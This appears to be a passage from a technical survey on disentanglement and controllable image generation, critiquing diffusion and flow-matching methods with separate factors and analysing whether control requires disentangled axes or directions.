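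### Diffusion and flow models with separate factors

Some researchers have recently argued that prompts and classifiers do not give enough control. Murthy and colleagues want to change a person's emotional expression while keeping the person recognisable, which they say existing methods often fail to do. Their system adds one set of numbers for identity and another for emotion to a frozen diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training separates the two sets and places similar emotions close together. They report better control and identity preservation than FLUX.1 Kontext, ControlNet and several other systems.

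Besides lacking separate factors, those systems differ from Controlla in architecture and training, and the ones that can't take sound as input received an emotion label instead of the audio. Two of the measures, for separation between the factors and for smooth paths between emotions, also reward properties that Controlla's training directly encourages. Emotion accuracy, face similarity and human ratings are fairer tests. Attributing any gain to the separation would require comparing the same diffusion model, trained on the same data, with and without the terms that separate the factors.

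Chi and colleagues use flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise to an image. Their model describes each image with several tokens, one intended for each factor, and splits the velocity at each location among them. They argue that ordinary training constrains only the total velocity, so several tokens may contribute to the same change. They therefore penalize overlap between the tokens' contributions.

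All the contributions at a location are fractions of the same velocity, so the penalty can reach zero only if different tokens act in different places. The penalty therefore suits floor colour and wall colour much better than the size and colour of one heart. Chi and colleagues report higher FactorVAE and DCI scores than earlier VAE, GAN and diffusion methods, but they support their claim of better control only with example images.

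*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2026) compares more closely matched models. These are diffusion autoencoders, in which an encoder summarises an image and a diffusion model reconstructs it from the summary. On 3D Shapes, 25 runs that differed only in their random seed ended with similar reconstruction quality but very different disentanglement. In a larger model, changing only the weight given to each noise level during training raised average DCI disentanglement from 0.83 to 0.93 and MIG from 0.22 to 0.40. These comparisons isolate the training change, but they measure codes and reconstructions instead of control.

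The 25 runs would make a good test of whether disentanglement helps. A researcher could train the same kind of classifier on each run's codes, with the same number of labels, and measure how often a requested change succeeds and what else it alters. If the disentangled runs gave better control, or equal control with fewer labels, the difference could not come from a stronger architecture or better images.

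### An axis, a direction, or any way to hold the rest still

The statement that control "needs disentanglement" can mean three different things. One is that each concept needs its own axis, which is false. The rotated model is a counterexample for both sampling and editing, and people successfully edit faces with GANs even though the original axes are no better than random directions.

Control doesn't even require each concept to have its own direction that a user can add to any code, although such directions are convenient and work for many attributes of faces. In the grid world of Higgins and colleagues, a user can control an object's column by rotating a point on a circle, even though the direction of each step differs from column to column. The classifiers that Engel and colleagues and Nie and colleagues used don't require such directions either.

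The remaining claim is that there must be some way to change one concept while the others stay fixed. For editing, this is hard to dispute because it nearly restates the definition of selective and independent control. Sampling can require less. If a decoder can draw large shapes only in blue, a user can still get a hundred large shapes, but no choice of codes will make any of them red. Härkönen and colleagues found limits of this kind in StyleGAN2, where a direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children, and a lipstick edit did little or nothing to male faces. Some other code might still produce a wrinkled child or a man wearing lipstick, but if no code does, finding better axes or directions won't help, and the generator itself has to change.
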